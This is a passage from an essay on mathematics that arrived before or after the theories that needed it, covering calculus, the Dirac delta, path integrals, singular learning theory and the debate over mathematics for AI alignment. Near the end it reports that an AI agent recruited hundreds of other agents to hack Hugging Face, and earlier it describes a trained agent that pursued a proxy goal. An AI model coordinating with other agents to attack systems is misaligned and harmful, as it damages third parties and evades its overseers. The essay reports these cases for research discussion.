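The theory requires probabilities, and Pierce says that those of English "do not exist in any precise sense", though he thinks the model describes real sources reasonably well. The entropy also depends on how much the modeller chooses to take into account. A machine that calculates the digits of π has zero entropy because its output is completely determined. An engineer who ignores this and treats the digits as random will assign them log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits each. Shannon discussed this example and allowed either choice.

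Shannon also set meaning aside because he considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem. Hartley had already done so, with a measure that depends only on the number of possible symbols and the length of the message. A page of random letters therefore has higher entropy than a page of English, which is odd if "information" is taken in its everyday sense. Warren Weaver, who wrote a commentary on the theory, distinguished transmitting symbols accurately from conveying meaning and from affecting the recipient's conduct. Shannon's work concerned accuracy, though Weaver argued that it had some bearing on the other two. In Carnap's terms, Shannon gave up a good deal of similarity to the everyday concept and gained a great deal of fruitfulness.

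Shannon may still have benefited from recent mathematics. Lundheim notes that researchers had used random processes for some years by 1948, but that ordinary electrical engineers did not learn about them. During the 1940s Stephen Rice studied random noise at Bell Laboratories, and Wiener wrote a wartime report on predicting random signals, which Shannon and Hendrik Bode reworked into a form easier for engineers to use. This work may have made it natural to think of a message as one sample from a random process, much as nineteenth-century mathematics made it natural for Cantor to treat a collection as an object. Such a habit can matter even when no particular theorem is missing, but it seems more important for noise than for entropy, since the four-letter source requires only mathematics that Nyquist used in 1924.

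Nyquist and Hartley helped Shannon in a different way from how Lebesgue helped Kolmogorov and Ricci helped Einstein. Hartley was already trying to measure information, whereas Lebesgue was not trying to define probability and Ricci was not trying to explain gravity. Hartley passed on the question, the idea of a choice among possible messages, and the reason for using a logarithm, so Shannon did not have to make these modelling decisions from scratch. A partial theory can also pass on its errors, such as Hartley's belief about what limits transmission. Pierce writes that he and Shannon both considered Nyquist's work more fruitful than Hartley's, even though Hartley had come closer to a general definition.

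## Theories that worked before their mathematics existed

People got correct answers from calculus, Dirac's delta function and Feynman's path integral for decades or longer before anyone could say exactly what they were calculating. These cases are the best evidence that a theory doesn't have to wait for its mathematics, because even their basic definitions were faulty or missing. Shannon's theorems, which were rigorously proved only later, and general relativity, which came two years before parallel transport, are weaker examples.

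### The vanishing increment

Isaac Newton worked out his version of the calculus in the 1660s, and Gottfried Leibniz published his own in 1684. One basic task is to find how fast a quantity such as x² changes as x grows. Increase x by a small amount o, and x² increases by

(x + o)² − x² = 2xo + o².

Dividing by o gives the average rate of change, 2x + o. Then let o vanish, which leaves 2x.

In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley objected to the last step. Dividing by o requires that o is not zero, but dropping it from 2x + o requires that it is zero, so the argument relies on contradictory assumptions. Berkeley mocked the vanishing increments as "ghosts of departed quantities".

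Berkeley did not dispute the results, but explained them by two errors that cancel. To find the tangent to the curve y = x², mathematicians treated a tiny piece of the curve as if it lay along the tangent. Over a step of length o, the curve rises by 2xo + o² and the tangent by only 2xo, so they overstated the tangent's rise by o². They then discarded o² as negligible, which removed the excess exactly. Berkeley showed this for a parabola, but his example gives no general reason to expect such errors to cancel.

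According to the Mathematical Association of America, Berkeley's arguments helped prompt Colin Maclaurin and the Bernoullis to work on firmer foundations. Augustin-Louis Cauchy built the calculus on limits in 1821, and Karl Weierstrass later gave the definition its modern form. The rate of change is the number L such that, for every tolerance ε above zero, the ratio of the change in the function to the increment is within ε of L for all sufficiently small increments other than zero. For x² and an increment o, the ratio is 2x + o, which is within ε of 2x whenever o is smaller than ε. The increment never has to be zero, so Berkeley's objection no longer applies.

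This definition uses only inequalities between ordinary numbers, and Archimedes had already reasoned in a similar way about areas, so mathematicians in 1684 had everything they needed to state it. Nineteenth-century mathematics was needed more for proving that limits exist, because such proofs often depend on the principle that the line has no gaps, which Richard Dedekind made precise in 1872. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson found a rigorous version of Leibniz's infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. One can construct them with an ultrafilter, the device used for numerosities. In Robinson's version, o is infinitesimal but not zero, and one rounds 2x + o to the nearest ordinary number, 2x.

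Meanwhile the calculus had passed some demanding tests. In November 1758 Alexis Clairaut used it to work out how Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet, and predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March, after an orbit of about 76 years.

Intuition was less reliable for infinite sums. Cauchy himself stated in 1821 that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite value at every point, their sum is continuous too. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception in 1826:

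sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Cauchy claimed that a convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum. The series sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − … is a counterexample. Every term is smooth, but the sum equals x/2 between −π and π and then jumps from π/2 to −π/2. To determine when Cauchy's claim holds, mathematicians had to distinguish kinds of convergence that he had treated as one, which required exact definitions.

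### Dirac's delta

In 1927 the physicist Paul Dirac introduced a function δ(x) that is zero everywhere except at x = 0 and whose integral is 1. It can represent the density of a particle with mass 1 and no width. Multiplying another function by δ and integrating picks out that function's value at zero:

∫ δ(x) f(x) dx = f(0).

No ordinary function behaves like this. A single point has size 0, so Lebesgue's integral of δ would be 0 even if δ were infinite at that point.

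Dirac knew this and called δ an "improper function". His rule was to use it only in expressions that one would eventually integrate. One can then replace δ with a rectangle of width w and height 1/w, integrate, and then let w shrink to zero. John von Neumann was not satisfied, and in 1932 he published a rigorous account of quantum mechanics that avoids δ.

Laurent Schwartz gave δ a general theory in the second half of the 1940s, partly anticipated by Sergei Sobolev in the 1930s. Schwartz stopped asking for the value of δ at each point and asked what it does to other functions. He chose as test functions those that one can differentiate any number of times and that are zero outside some bounded interval. A distribution is a rule T that turns each test function φ into a number, subject to conditions of linearity and continuity. An ordinary function g supplies the rule T(φ) = ∫ g(x)φ(x) dx.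 The rule for δ is simply

δ(φ) = φ(0).

Distributions also have derivatives. For a smooth function g, integration by parts gives ∫ g′φ dx = −∫ gφ′ dx, because φ is zero far from the origin. Schwartz took this as the definition for every distribution, so that T′(φ) = −T(φ′). Consider the step function H, which is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its derivative is the rule

H′(φ) = −∫₀^∞ φ′(x) dx = φ(0),

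which is δ. Physicists had long said that the derivative of a sudden step is a spike of area 1, and this is now a theorem.

Some of the mathematics needed to formalize Dirac's δ function existed before he introduced it. Radon's measures of 1913 include one that gives size 1 to every set containing zero and size 0 to every other set, and integrating f with respect to it gives f(0). A mathematician could therefore have made sense of δ at once. But Dirac also used the derivative of δ, which turns f into −f′(0). No measure does that, so formalizing the derivative required Schwartz's theory of distributions, or something like it.

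Schwartz's theory also shows where the old manipulations become unsafe. For example, the product of 1/x, x and δ depends on which two are multiplied first. Multiplying x by δ first gives 0, because x is zero where δ is concentrated. Multiplying 1/x by x first gives 1, so the full product is δ. Schwartz proved in 1954 that no way of multiplying all distributions can keep all the usual rules. This matters in physics because quantum fields behave like distributions, and physicists multiply them at the same point.

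### Feynman's sum over paths

Richard Feynman's 1948 formulation of quantum mechanics gives the probability that a particle goes from one place to another. Each possible path contributes the complex number exp(iS/ħ). Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and S is the action, which is the particle's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, integrated over the time of the journey. Adding the contributions of all paths and squaring the magnitude of the total gives the probability.

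To carry out the sum, Feynman divided the time into n steps and integrated over the particle's position at the end of each step except the last, where the position is fixed. For any n, this is an integral over finitely many numbers. The difficulty comes when n goes to infinity, because the space of paths has infinitely many dimensions and no analogue of volume. A ball of radius 1.5 in such a space contains infinitely many separate balls of radius ½, one centred at distance 1 along each perpendicular direction. If the small balls all had the same positive volume, the large ball would have infinite volume by countable additivity.

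Mathematicians found ways around this for a single particle. Mark Kac showed in 1949 that replacing time with an imaginary quantity turns the oscillating factor into a decaying one and the sum into an average over Brownian paths, for which Wiener had already defined a measure. In 1964 Edward Nelson proved that Feynman's limit exists for a wide class of forces.

Fields are harder to formalize because a field has a value at every point of space and time. By the 1970s James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and others had constructed simple interacting fields in two and three spacetime dimensions. The real world has four, and physicists had used formulas for the simplest such theory in four dimensions for decades before 2021. That year, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that a standard way of constructing it, from a grid of points with ever finer spacing, produces a field that does not interact.

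In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a class of field theories that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. Their theory seemed to predict charged particles without mass, which nobody had seen. Yang later explained that they published anyway because the theory was beautiful and because field theory had succeeded remarkably well without an exact mathematical description, so it might solve this problem too (字母榜, 2026, *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?*). Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations and kept them to himself.

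On 26 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The proof concerns the pure theory, without matter particles, in four dimensions. It starts from a lattice, a grid of points in spacetime on which the path integral is an ordinary integral, and takes the limit as the spacing shrinks. A computer checked the proof in the formal language Lean, and a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, confirmed in November that it establishes the result.

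The committee struggled mainly with the definition. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed object is Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the construction passed. This is a technical version of Strawson's objection, and answering it required experts in the subject.

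The proof does not show that the infinite-volume limit is unique, and experts do not yet fully understand the argument, according to Antipov (2026) in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*. It also does not establish a mass gap, a minimum energy needed to excite the field, which the million-dollar Millennium Prize also requires. That problem was still open on 1 December, according to Antipov (2026) in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*. The gap has been proved on a lattice with strong coupling, and Reservoir's *lgt*, a Lean project, completed a computer-checked proof in May 2026. But reaching continuous spacetime requires weak coupling on the lattice, so the result does not carry over. OpenAI also announced constructions of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and of a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee released that material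 on 25 November, before assessing it.

### What users relied on

Physicists had measurements in place of proofs. Jaffe and Edward Witten, quoted in nLab's *quantization of Yang-Mills theory*, write that quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, was known by the 1950s to be extremely accurate. Its prediction for the electron's magnetism now agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion. Chatterjee (2019), in *Yang–Mills for mathematicians*, finds it remarkable that physicists can calculate so accurately without really understanding what quantum field theories are.

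Physicists also had rules about which steps were safe. Calculations in quantum electrodynamics produce infinities, which cancel when every answer is expressed in terms of the electron's measured mass and charge, a rule called renormalization. The answer is then a series in powers of the squared charge. In 1952 Freeman Dyson argued that this series does not converge. If it did, it would also give sensible answers for a small negative squared charge, but in such a world like charges would attract and empty space would collapse into ever more particles. Physicists therefore add up only the first few terms. This practice is hard to justify from first principles, but a bad rule would soon have led to wrong numbers.

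Rules of this kind lose most of their support where measurements cannot settle a question. According to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physics blog, physicists normally rely on well-tested approximations and simulations, but in a sufficiently controversial case they had no proof to convince sceptics. The blogger had also imagined that, in the search for an existence proof, one person could be sure they had solved the problem while another was equally sure the solution was unsatisfactory.

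In pure mathematics, Italian geometers of the early twentieth century relied heavily on intuition, with great success at first. In the 1930s Francesco Severi developed a theory of sets of points on surfaces, and one of its central claims stood until David Mumford disproved it in 1968. No physical observation could have exposed the mistake sooner. A definition of deception has a similar problem. People can compare it with clear examples, but no instrument independently measures how much deception a conversation contains.

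### Dyson's missed opportunities

Mathematicians can also have the tools for a theory and leave them unused. In a lecture called *Missed Opportunities*, Dyson (1972) argued that mathematics and physics had seriously held each other back by not listening to one another. One of his examples is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, published in 1865. In empty space, a wave u travelling along one direction x obeys

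∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²,

where c is the speed of light. A mathematician might have asked which changes of coordinates preserve the form of this equation. In Newton's mechanics, an observer moving at speed v uses x′ = x − vt and t′ = t. Substituting these gives

∂²u/∂t′² − 2v ∂²u/∂x′∂t′ = (c² − v²) ∂²u/∂x′²,

which has an extra term and a different coefficient. The form does survive under another change of coordinates,

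x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Suppose v is 60% of the speed of light, so that γ = 1.25. After one second, a pulse of light has gone one light-second. In the new coordinates, its distance in light-seconds and its time in seconds are both 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so its speed is still c. The two observers disagree about how much time has passed, which is the central claim of Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity.

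Mathematicians could easily have done the algebra in 1865, and by the 1870s Felix Klein and Sophus Lie were studying geometry and differential equations through the transformations that preserve them. Dyson drew on Hermann Minkowski's 1908 observation that the transformations preserving Newton's equations are the limit of those preserving Maxwell's as the speed of light, c, goes to infinity, and that the version with finite c is mathematically more natural. Dyson thought that if mathematicians had taken Maxwell's equations as seriously as their predecessors took Newton's, they would have discovered special relativity themselves.

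Studying the symmetries of the wave equation may not have been enough to arrive at special relativity. In 1887 Woldemar Voigt found almost the Lorentz transformation while studying that equation, but he concluded nothing from it about clocks. Hendrik Lorentz had the full version by 1904 but treated the transformed time, t′, as a mathematical aid. Einstein decided that t′ is the time a moving clock shows, which he could not have derived from the equation's symmetries alone.

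## Algebraic geometry and the complexity of neural networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers tune until the function fits a collection of examples. How well it then predicts new data depends on how complex the resulting solution is. A network that memorizes its examples one by one is more complex than one that learns the rule behind them. In 1999 the statistician Sumio Watanabe made this idea of complexity precise using a theorem in algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka had proved in 1964. The resulting field is called singular learning theory.

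### Counting parameters

Statisticians traditionally measured a model's complexity by its number of parameters, d. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible parameter settings. The model's probability for the data is an average over the prior, and the free energy is minus the logarithm of that probability. A low free energy means that the model predicted the data well.

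Suppose only one setting of a model's d parameters is right, and the loss, a measure of average error, rises around it like a bowl. With n observations, each parameter can be estimated to within about 1/√n. The settings that fit the data have a total prior probability of about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of this is (d/2) log n. In 1978, Gideon Schwarz used this quantity as the penalty in a criterion for choosing between models. With 1,000 observations, each extra parameter adds about 3.5 to the penalty.

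The argument fails for neural networks. Suppose a tiny network has output a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that is zero at zero, and the correct output is always zero. The network is correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the correct settings form two crossing lines, and no amount of data can determine both parameters.

Counting parameters also doesn't distinguish memorizing from learning. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites a 2017 result by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that large networks can fit their training examples perfectly even when the labels are random. A network trained on random labels has as many parameters as the same network trained on real ones.

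### Measuring volume instead

Watanabe's measure depends on how many parameter settings are nearly as good as the best. Let K be the amount by which a setting's expected loss exceeds the minimum. In one of two simple cases Levine compares, K = w² for a single parameter w between −1 and 1, and the settings with K ≤ ε form an interval of length 2√ε.

If K = a²b² on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the settings with K ≤ ε surround the two axes. Their area is

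4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε).

For ε = 0.0001 this area is about 0.22, or 5.6% of the square. The bowl-shaped loss a² + b² also has two parameters, but its near-optimal settings form a disc of area πε, about 700 times smaller.

In general, the volume of near-optimal settings shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. For a bowl, λ = d/2 and m = 1. For w², λ = ½ and m = 1, while for a²b², λ is still ½ and m = 2. So by this measure the second parameter in a²b² adds almost nothing to the model's complexity.

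### Hironaka's theorem

A singularity is a point where a curve or surface is not smooth, such as the point where the two axes cross. Hironaka proved that one can always resolve singularities by describing the space in new coordinates, found in finitely many steps called blow-ups. In the form Watanabe uses, the theorem applies to any loss that equals a power series near each point. It guarantees coordinates in which the loss is a product of powers, multiplied at most by a positive factor that does not affect λ.

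A blow-up replaces a point with the set of directions through it. For the loss a² + b², we substitute a = u and b = uv, so that v is the slope of the line from the origin to (a, b). The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), which is a power of u times a positive factor. The area element da db becomes |u| du dv.

To find λ, suppose a coordinate u appears as u^(2k) in the loss and as |u|^h in the volume factor. Then u^(2k) ≤ ε when |u| ≤ ε^(1/2k), and the volume of that region is proportional to ε^((h+1)/2k). With several coordinates, λ is the smallest of these exponents, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For a² + b², k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 1, which equals d/2 as expected. The loss a²b² is already a product, and both coordinates give the exponent ½.

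Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines*, the 1999 paper, works through a network with four parameters and output a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(ex), where the correct output is again zero. Near the origin, the loss behaves like

(ab + ce)² + (ab³ + ce³)².

Watanabe substitutes a = p, b = q³s − qrs, c = prs and e = q. Then ab + ce = pq³s, and ab³ + ce³ is also a multiple of pq³s. The loss is therefore p²q⁶s² times a positive factor, and the substitution multiplies volumes by |pq³s|. The exponents are 1 for p, 4/6 for q and 1 for s, and λ is the smallest of these, 2/3. Counting parameters would have given λ = 2.

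### Free energy and prediction error

Watanabe's main theorem replaces d/2 with λ in the free energy:

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

Here Sₙ is the average of −log q over the observations, where q is their true probability. The expected generalization error is the average extra code length per observation, in Shannon's sense, from using the model's predictions in place of the true probabilities. It equals the expected increase in Fₙ − nSₙ when one more observation arrives. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n,

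E[Gₙ] ≈ λ/n.

For the four-parameter network with 1,000 observations, the penalty is 4.6 instead of 13.8, and the expected error is 0.00067 instead of 0.002. The theorem assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true probabilities exactly. It also assumes that predictions average over all settings, weighted by posterior probability, which is the prior reweighted by how well each setting fits the data.

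The same network can contain several different solutions, each with its own local λ. Among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior puts more and more weight on the one with the smallest λ as data accumulate. If one solution fits better but has a larger λ, the balance depends on the number of observations, n. Suppose a simple solution has a λ that is 5 lower than a complex one's, but a loss that is 0.01 higher per observation. Its lower λ gives it an advantage of 5 log n, and its higher loss a disadvantage of 0.01n, so the posterior puts more weight on the simple solution up to about 4,200 observations and on the complex one after that.

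### Thirty-five years after Hironaka

The learning coefficient λ can be defined without Hironaka's theorem, as the limit of log V(ε)/log ε. For losses as simple as a²b², ordinary calculus gives λ. The hard parts are proving that the volume follows such a law for every network that meets Watanabe's conditions, and calculating λ. In the 1999 paper, Watanabe proved the law with b-functions, a tool that Mikio Sato, Joseph Bernstein and others developed in the 1970s, and used Hironaka's theorem to calculate λ. But he also drew on Masaki Kashiwara's proof that the exponents are rational, which relies on Hironaka's theorem. In his 2022 review, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe derives the law directly from the resolution of singularities.

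Besides the missing bowl, the older approach had a problem with randomness. The loss on a sample differs from the expected loss by a random amount, which the proof has to divide by √K. Both are zero at every perfect setting, and near a singularity their ratio has no single limit. The resolution helps because, in Hironaka's coordinates, the numerator and denominator share a factor that cancels. Statisticians had already run into trouble by 1993, when Hagiwara and colleagues published a paper on the problem of using a standard criterion, also based on counting parameters, to choose the size of a neural network.

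The 35-year lag resembles the one between Ricci's calculus and general relativity. Schwarz's criterion appeared 14 years after Hironaka's theorem, and neural networks with several layers came into wide use only in the 1980s, so for much of that time nobody was asking the question. Once people did ask it, the general theorem depended on the older mathematics more clearly than Shannon's theorems did. Watanabe also chose to identify complexity with the volume of nearly optimal settings. The best argument for this modelling choice is the formula for generalization error.

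### Measurements on language models

Mathematicians know the exact coefficient for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists deep linear networks, which multiply matrices together, among these, but derives only upper bounds for three-layer networks. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. They draw parameter settings at random near the trained one, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much higher their average loss is than the trained network's. Edmund Lau and colleagues developed this local method from one that Watanabe published in 2012.

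*From Global to Local* (2025) tests several samplers on deep linear networks, where the correct values are known. It reports that the usual sampler's estimates are too low at the more singular solutions. Some alternatives give estimates that are too high.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, sought an independent check using Pythia, a family of openly available language models with saved copies from throughout training. If many nearby settings work almost as well, it should be possible to round the parameters more coarsely with little loss of performance. The theory predicts that the number of bits needed per parameter grows in proportion to λ/d. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they rounded until the loss had risen by 0.5, and found that the bits needed were linearly related to the estimated λ over much of training (R² = 0.98). This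 is encouraging, but the fits leave out some of the saved copies, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate to some extent anyway. Urdshals and colleagues also think their estimates of λ probably differ from the true values.

A harder test is whether the geometry matches what a network's parts do. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets. They intervened on its 144 components to find which ones mattered, then measured each component's geometry at 154 points in training. Changes in a component's curvature tracked changes in its causal effect, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, though much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. Curvature is also the part of the geometry that classical statistics already used, so the result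 only weakly supports the singular theory.

Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem with the usual sampler. It moved each parameter by several times the parameter's own size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the sampler close enough to the trained solution to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the prior. Published values for large models may therefore be poor measures of the region immediately around the trained solution.

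### Bayesian theory and gradient descent

The main objection to applying singular learning theory is that developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, not Bayesian averaging. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single parameter setting in the direction that lowers the loss on a small random batch of examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but describes its link to gradient descent as a conjecture.

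One reply is that the randomness in training pushes networks towards more singular solutions. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, analyses gradient descent with noise that is equally strong in every direction. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero on both axes, and the valley around the x-axis has a width proportional to 1/x², so it widens towards the origin. A setting that starts on the x-axis drifts towards the origin, reaches it and then stays on the y-axis, where λ is ¼ instead of ½. Larsson derives a candidate for this behaviour under very general losses, but does not prove that the training process converges to it. The noise in ordinary gradient descent also varies in strength with direction, which the method does not cover in general.

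Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that gradient descent settles into a modified Bayesian posterior that gives more weight to regions training can easily reach. In their experiments, parameters moved more slowly late in training than ordinary diffusion would predict. Part of the objection still holds after this reply, since a solution with a very small λ is irrelevant if training cannot reach it.

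The definition of λ does not work for some stages of training. In deep linear networks, the loss can fall in steps, with long plateaus near saddle points, where it rises in some directions and falls in others. Some parameter settings near a saddle have lower loss than the saddle, so the volume in the definition of λ does not shrink to zero. Levine lists finding a suitable replacement as an open problem.

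### Why the selected solution matters for alignment

Two networks can have the same training loss and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still headed right. "Go right" and "go to the coin" fit the training levels equally well, and testing on more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished them.

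With a theory of which solution training selects, developers could anticipate such cases. If training behaved like Bayesian learning, it would favour the solution with the smaller λ. That might well be "go right", since nothing in the theory connects a small λ with what the developers intended. The developers could put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels. The total loss from going right would then grow in proportion to n, while any advantage in simplicity would grow only as log n, so with enough levels the posterior would favour going to the coin.

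Nobody can yet do the corresponding calculation for gradient descent. Levine asks how likely a trained network is to go right in a one-dimensional version of the game when a given share of the training levels have the coin somewhere else. The question is open even for a network with two hidden neurons.

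## The dispute over whether AI alignment lacks mathematics

The question about the coin game is exact enough that a mathematician can tell what would count as an answer. Questions about many concepts in AI alignment are not yet that exact, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the necessary mathematics does not exist. Others think the search for definitions mainly lacks contact with real AI systems.

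### Rockets without calculus

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the theory of alignment, explained its research by describing an imaginary world where engineers have built aeroplanes and simple rockets by trial and error, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. The engineers plan to reach the Moon by pointing a rocket at it and letting the pilot steer. Some theorists object that nobody can aim the rocket because nobody knows what path leads to the Moon.

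The theorists work on the much simpler problem of how fast a cannon must fire a ball for it to keep circling a perfectly round, airless Earth. They don't expect anyone to travel by cannon, but they think that people who can't solve this problem can't plan a flight to the Moon either. They also keep needing to calculate a position from a changing acceleration, which they try to do by adding up many tiny steps. This corresponds to MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

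The cannonball problem needs less mathematics than the story suggests. A ball falls about 4.9 metres in its first second. By Pythagoras's theorem, the Earth's surface drops 4.9 metres below a straight line over a distance of about 7.9 km. A ball fired level at 7.9 km per second therefore falls just as fast as the ground curves away, and stays at the same height. Galileo knew both the theorem and the law of fall, but he did not make the modelling decision to treat the Moon as a falling body. Calculus matters more for the rocket's flight, because gravity weakens with distance and the rocket's acceleration keeps changing. So even in MIRI's own example, the theorists lack an idea as well as a mathematical tool.

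The analogy also assumes that the simple problem and the real one obey the same laws. Cannonballs and rockets do, but nobody has shown that the idealised agents MIRI studied have much in common with trained neural networks. Everyone in the story knows the target is the Moon, whereas people disagree about what a well-aligned AI would do. The story doesn't explain why the engineers couldn't learn from failed launches. MIRI argues elsewhere that people might not survive a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI.

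### A mathematics of roles

A more ambitious argument is that AI, biology, linguistics and the social sciences all lack a general mathematical method for explaining things by their role in something larger. Physics has a general method for explaining a system by its parts, which is to write down equations for the parts and calculate what they do together. But the function of a heart, the meaning of a word and the purpose of a chess move all depend on a larger context. Shannon's theory gives the number of bits in a copy of *Hamlet* but not its meaning, which depends on readers. Game theory requires someone to decide first who the players are and what they want, which may be the hard part for a social scientist.

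On this view, the missing mathematics could be about as simple as calculus, and someone could have developed it in the seventeenth century. Researchers have overlooked it because they keep turning questions about purpose into questions about mechanism.

A sceptical reply is that even the 1950s were too early, because most of the relevant mathematics was still undeveloped. The usual example is category theory, which describes mathematical objects through the maps between them. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced it in 1945 for problems in algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. It is unclear whether a theory of purposes needs category theory, but if it does, nobody could have built one in 1700.

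Neither side has the kind of evidence that the historical cases offer. Broggi's mistake about infinite sums and Abraham's trouble with a varying speed of light show exactly where the existing mathematics was inadequate, but nobody has pointed to a calculation about roles that fails in the same way. Existing mathematics already handles roles in chess fairly well, since one can define the role of a move as the difference it makes to the chance of winning. That definition relies on players agreeing on what counts as winning, and members of a society often don't agree on a goal. Choosing a goal is a modelling decision that would still be necessary with a new calculus.

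### Levine's list

The mathematician Levine also argues that safe AI requires new mathematics, and is much more precise about where it is needed. Levine wants AI systems to be legible (people can understand how they represent concepts), steerable (simple interventions change their behaviour predictably) and cooperative (they interact well with people and other AIs). Levine's survey goes through the fields of mathematics and gives open problems for each.

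One of these concerns how a language model stores concepts. A model seems to use far more concepts than its internal state has dimensions. According to a popular hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the directions are only roughly at right angles. For example, five concepts fit into two dimensions if neighbouring directions are 72° apart. When two neighbours are both active at strength 1, reading either one gives 1.31 instead of 1. The model can tolerate such errors as long as few concepts are active at once.

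Mathematicians can use compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, to determine when they can recover the active concepts exactly. But the theory requires a list of the directions, and nobody has one for a trained network. Researchers look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's internal states from a few directions at a time. The training objective includes a penalty equal to the total strength of the directions it uses.

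Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles and are often active together, each at strength 1. Using both true directions incurs a penalty of 2. A single direction halfway between them reproduces their sum at strength √2, with a penalty of only about 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore learn a combined concept that the language model does not use. Existing theorems avoid this problem by assuming that concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations, but real concepts do not. Levine asks for a theorem that specifies when the method finds the true directions and when it merges them.

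This example passes the second check, because an existing tool fails at an identifiable point. But the missing piece is a theorem about familiar objects. The same is true of seven of the eight numbered problems in the survey. The exception is the replacement for the learning coefficient at saddle points, which still lacks a definition. Levine's list is good evidence that mathematicians should extend the theories they have, but weaker evidence that alignment needs a new field of mathematics comparable to calculus.

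Levine also accepts that mathematics cannot settle what AI ought to do or who should decide. One of the survey's examples is a content recommender meant to benefit its users. If its developers leave "benefit" undefined and measure the time people spend on the platform, content that makes people angry or anxious can score well, and a better theorem about time spent would not fix that.

### Working without experiments

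Agent foundations is research that seeks mathematical definitions of agents, goals, beliefs and related notions. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes doing this work by reading mathematics, thinking hard and trying to prove theorems, without feeling the need for an experiment. Altair argues that chemists had to find the laws behind the phenomena they observed, whereas in AI people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and have to work out which phenomena will follow. Powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to experiment on, and Altair thinks existing models do not show the relevant phenomenon.

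That last claim has become harder to defend. According to Levine, in July 2026 an AI agent gave hundreds of other agents the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and they adopted it. A theory of agents should probably cover such cases.

Altair's model for the field is the theory of computation. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked it out without knowing anything about transistors. Altair also wrote that Turing developed the theory to build better computers. A commenter citing Andrew Hodges's biography objected that Turing was trying to solve a problem of Hilbert's in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted to being unsure. If the commenter is right, computation is still an example of a definition found without experiments, but a weaker example of people seeking a definition because they needed it for engineering.

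The longest critical comment under Altair's essay makes several objections. People remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did, so a few famous successes are weak evidence about the odds for a new attempt. Computation may also be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and nobody knows in advance whether agency is another. Finally, humans and current AI models can both be studied now, and both behave like agents in some ways and not in others. The commenter would want a theory to explain which, and sees little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI if it explains nothing about either.

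Another commenter replied that information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's ideas about simultaneity all began with thinking, and that most experiments fail too. A low success rate can be acceptable if the successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that scientists refined those ideas by testing them, and that a failed experiment at least rules something out.

Altair then narrowed the claim considerably, saying that research without experiments can still have contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether the assumptions match the world, and wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years, Altair had no theory to test and expected to need perhaps a few more years. This is a reasonable position for one researcher, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether the work is progressing slowly or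 not at all.

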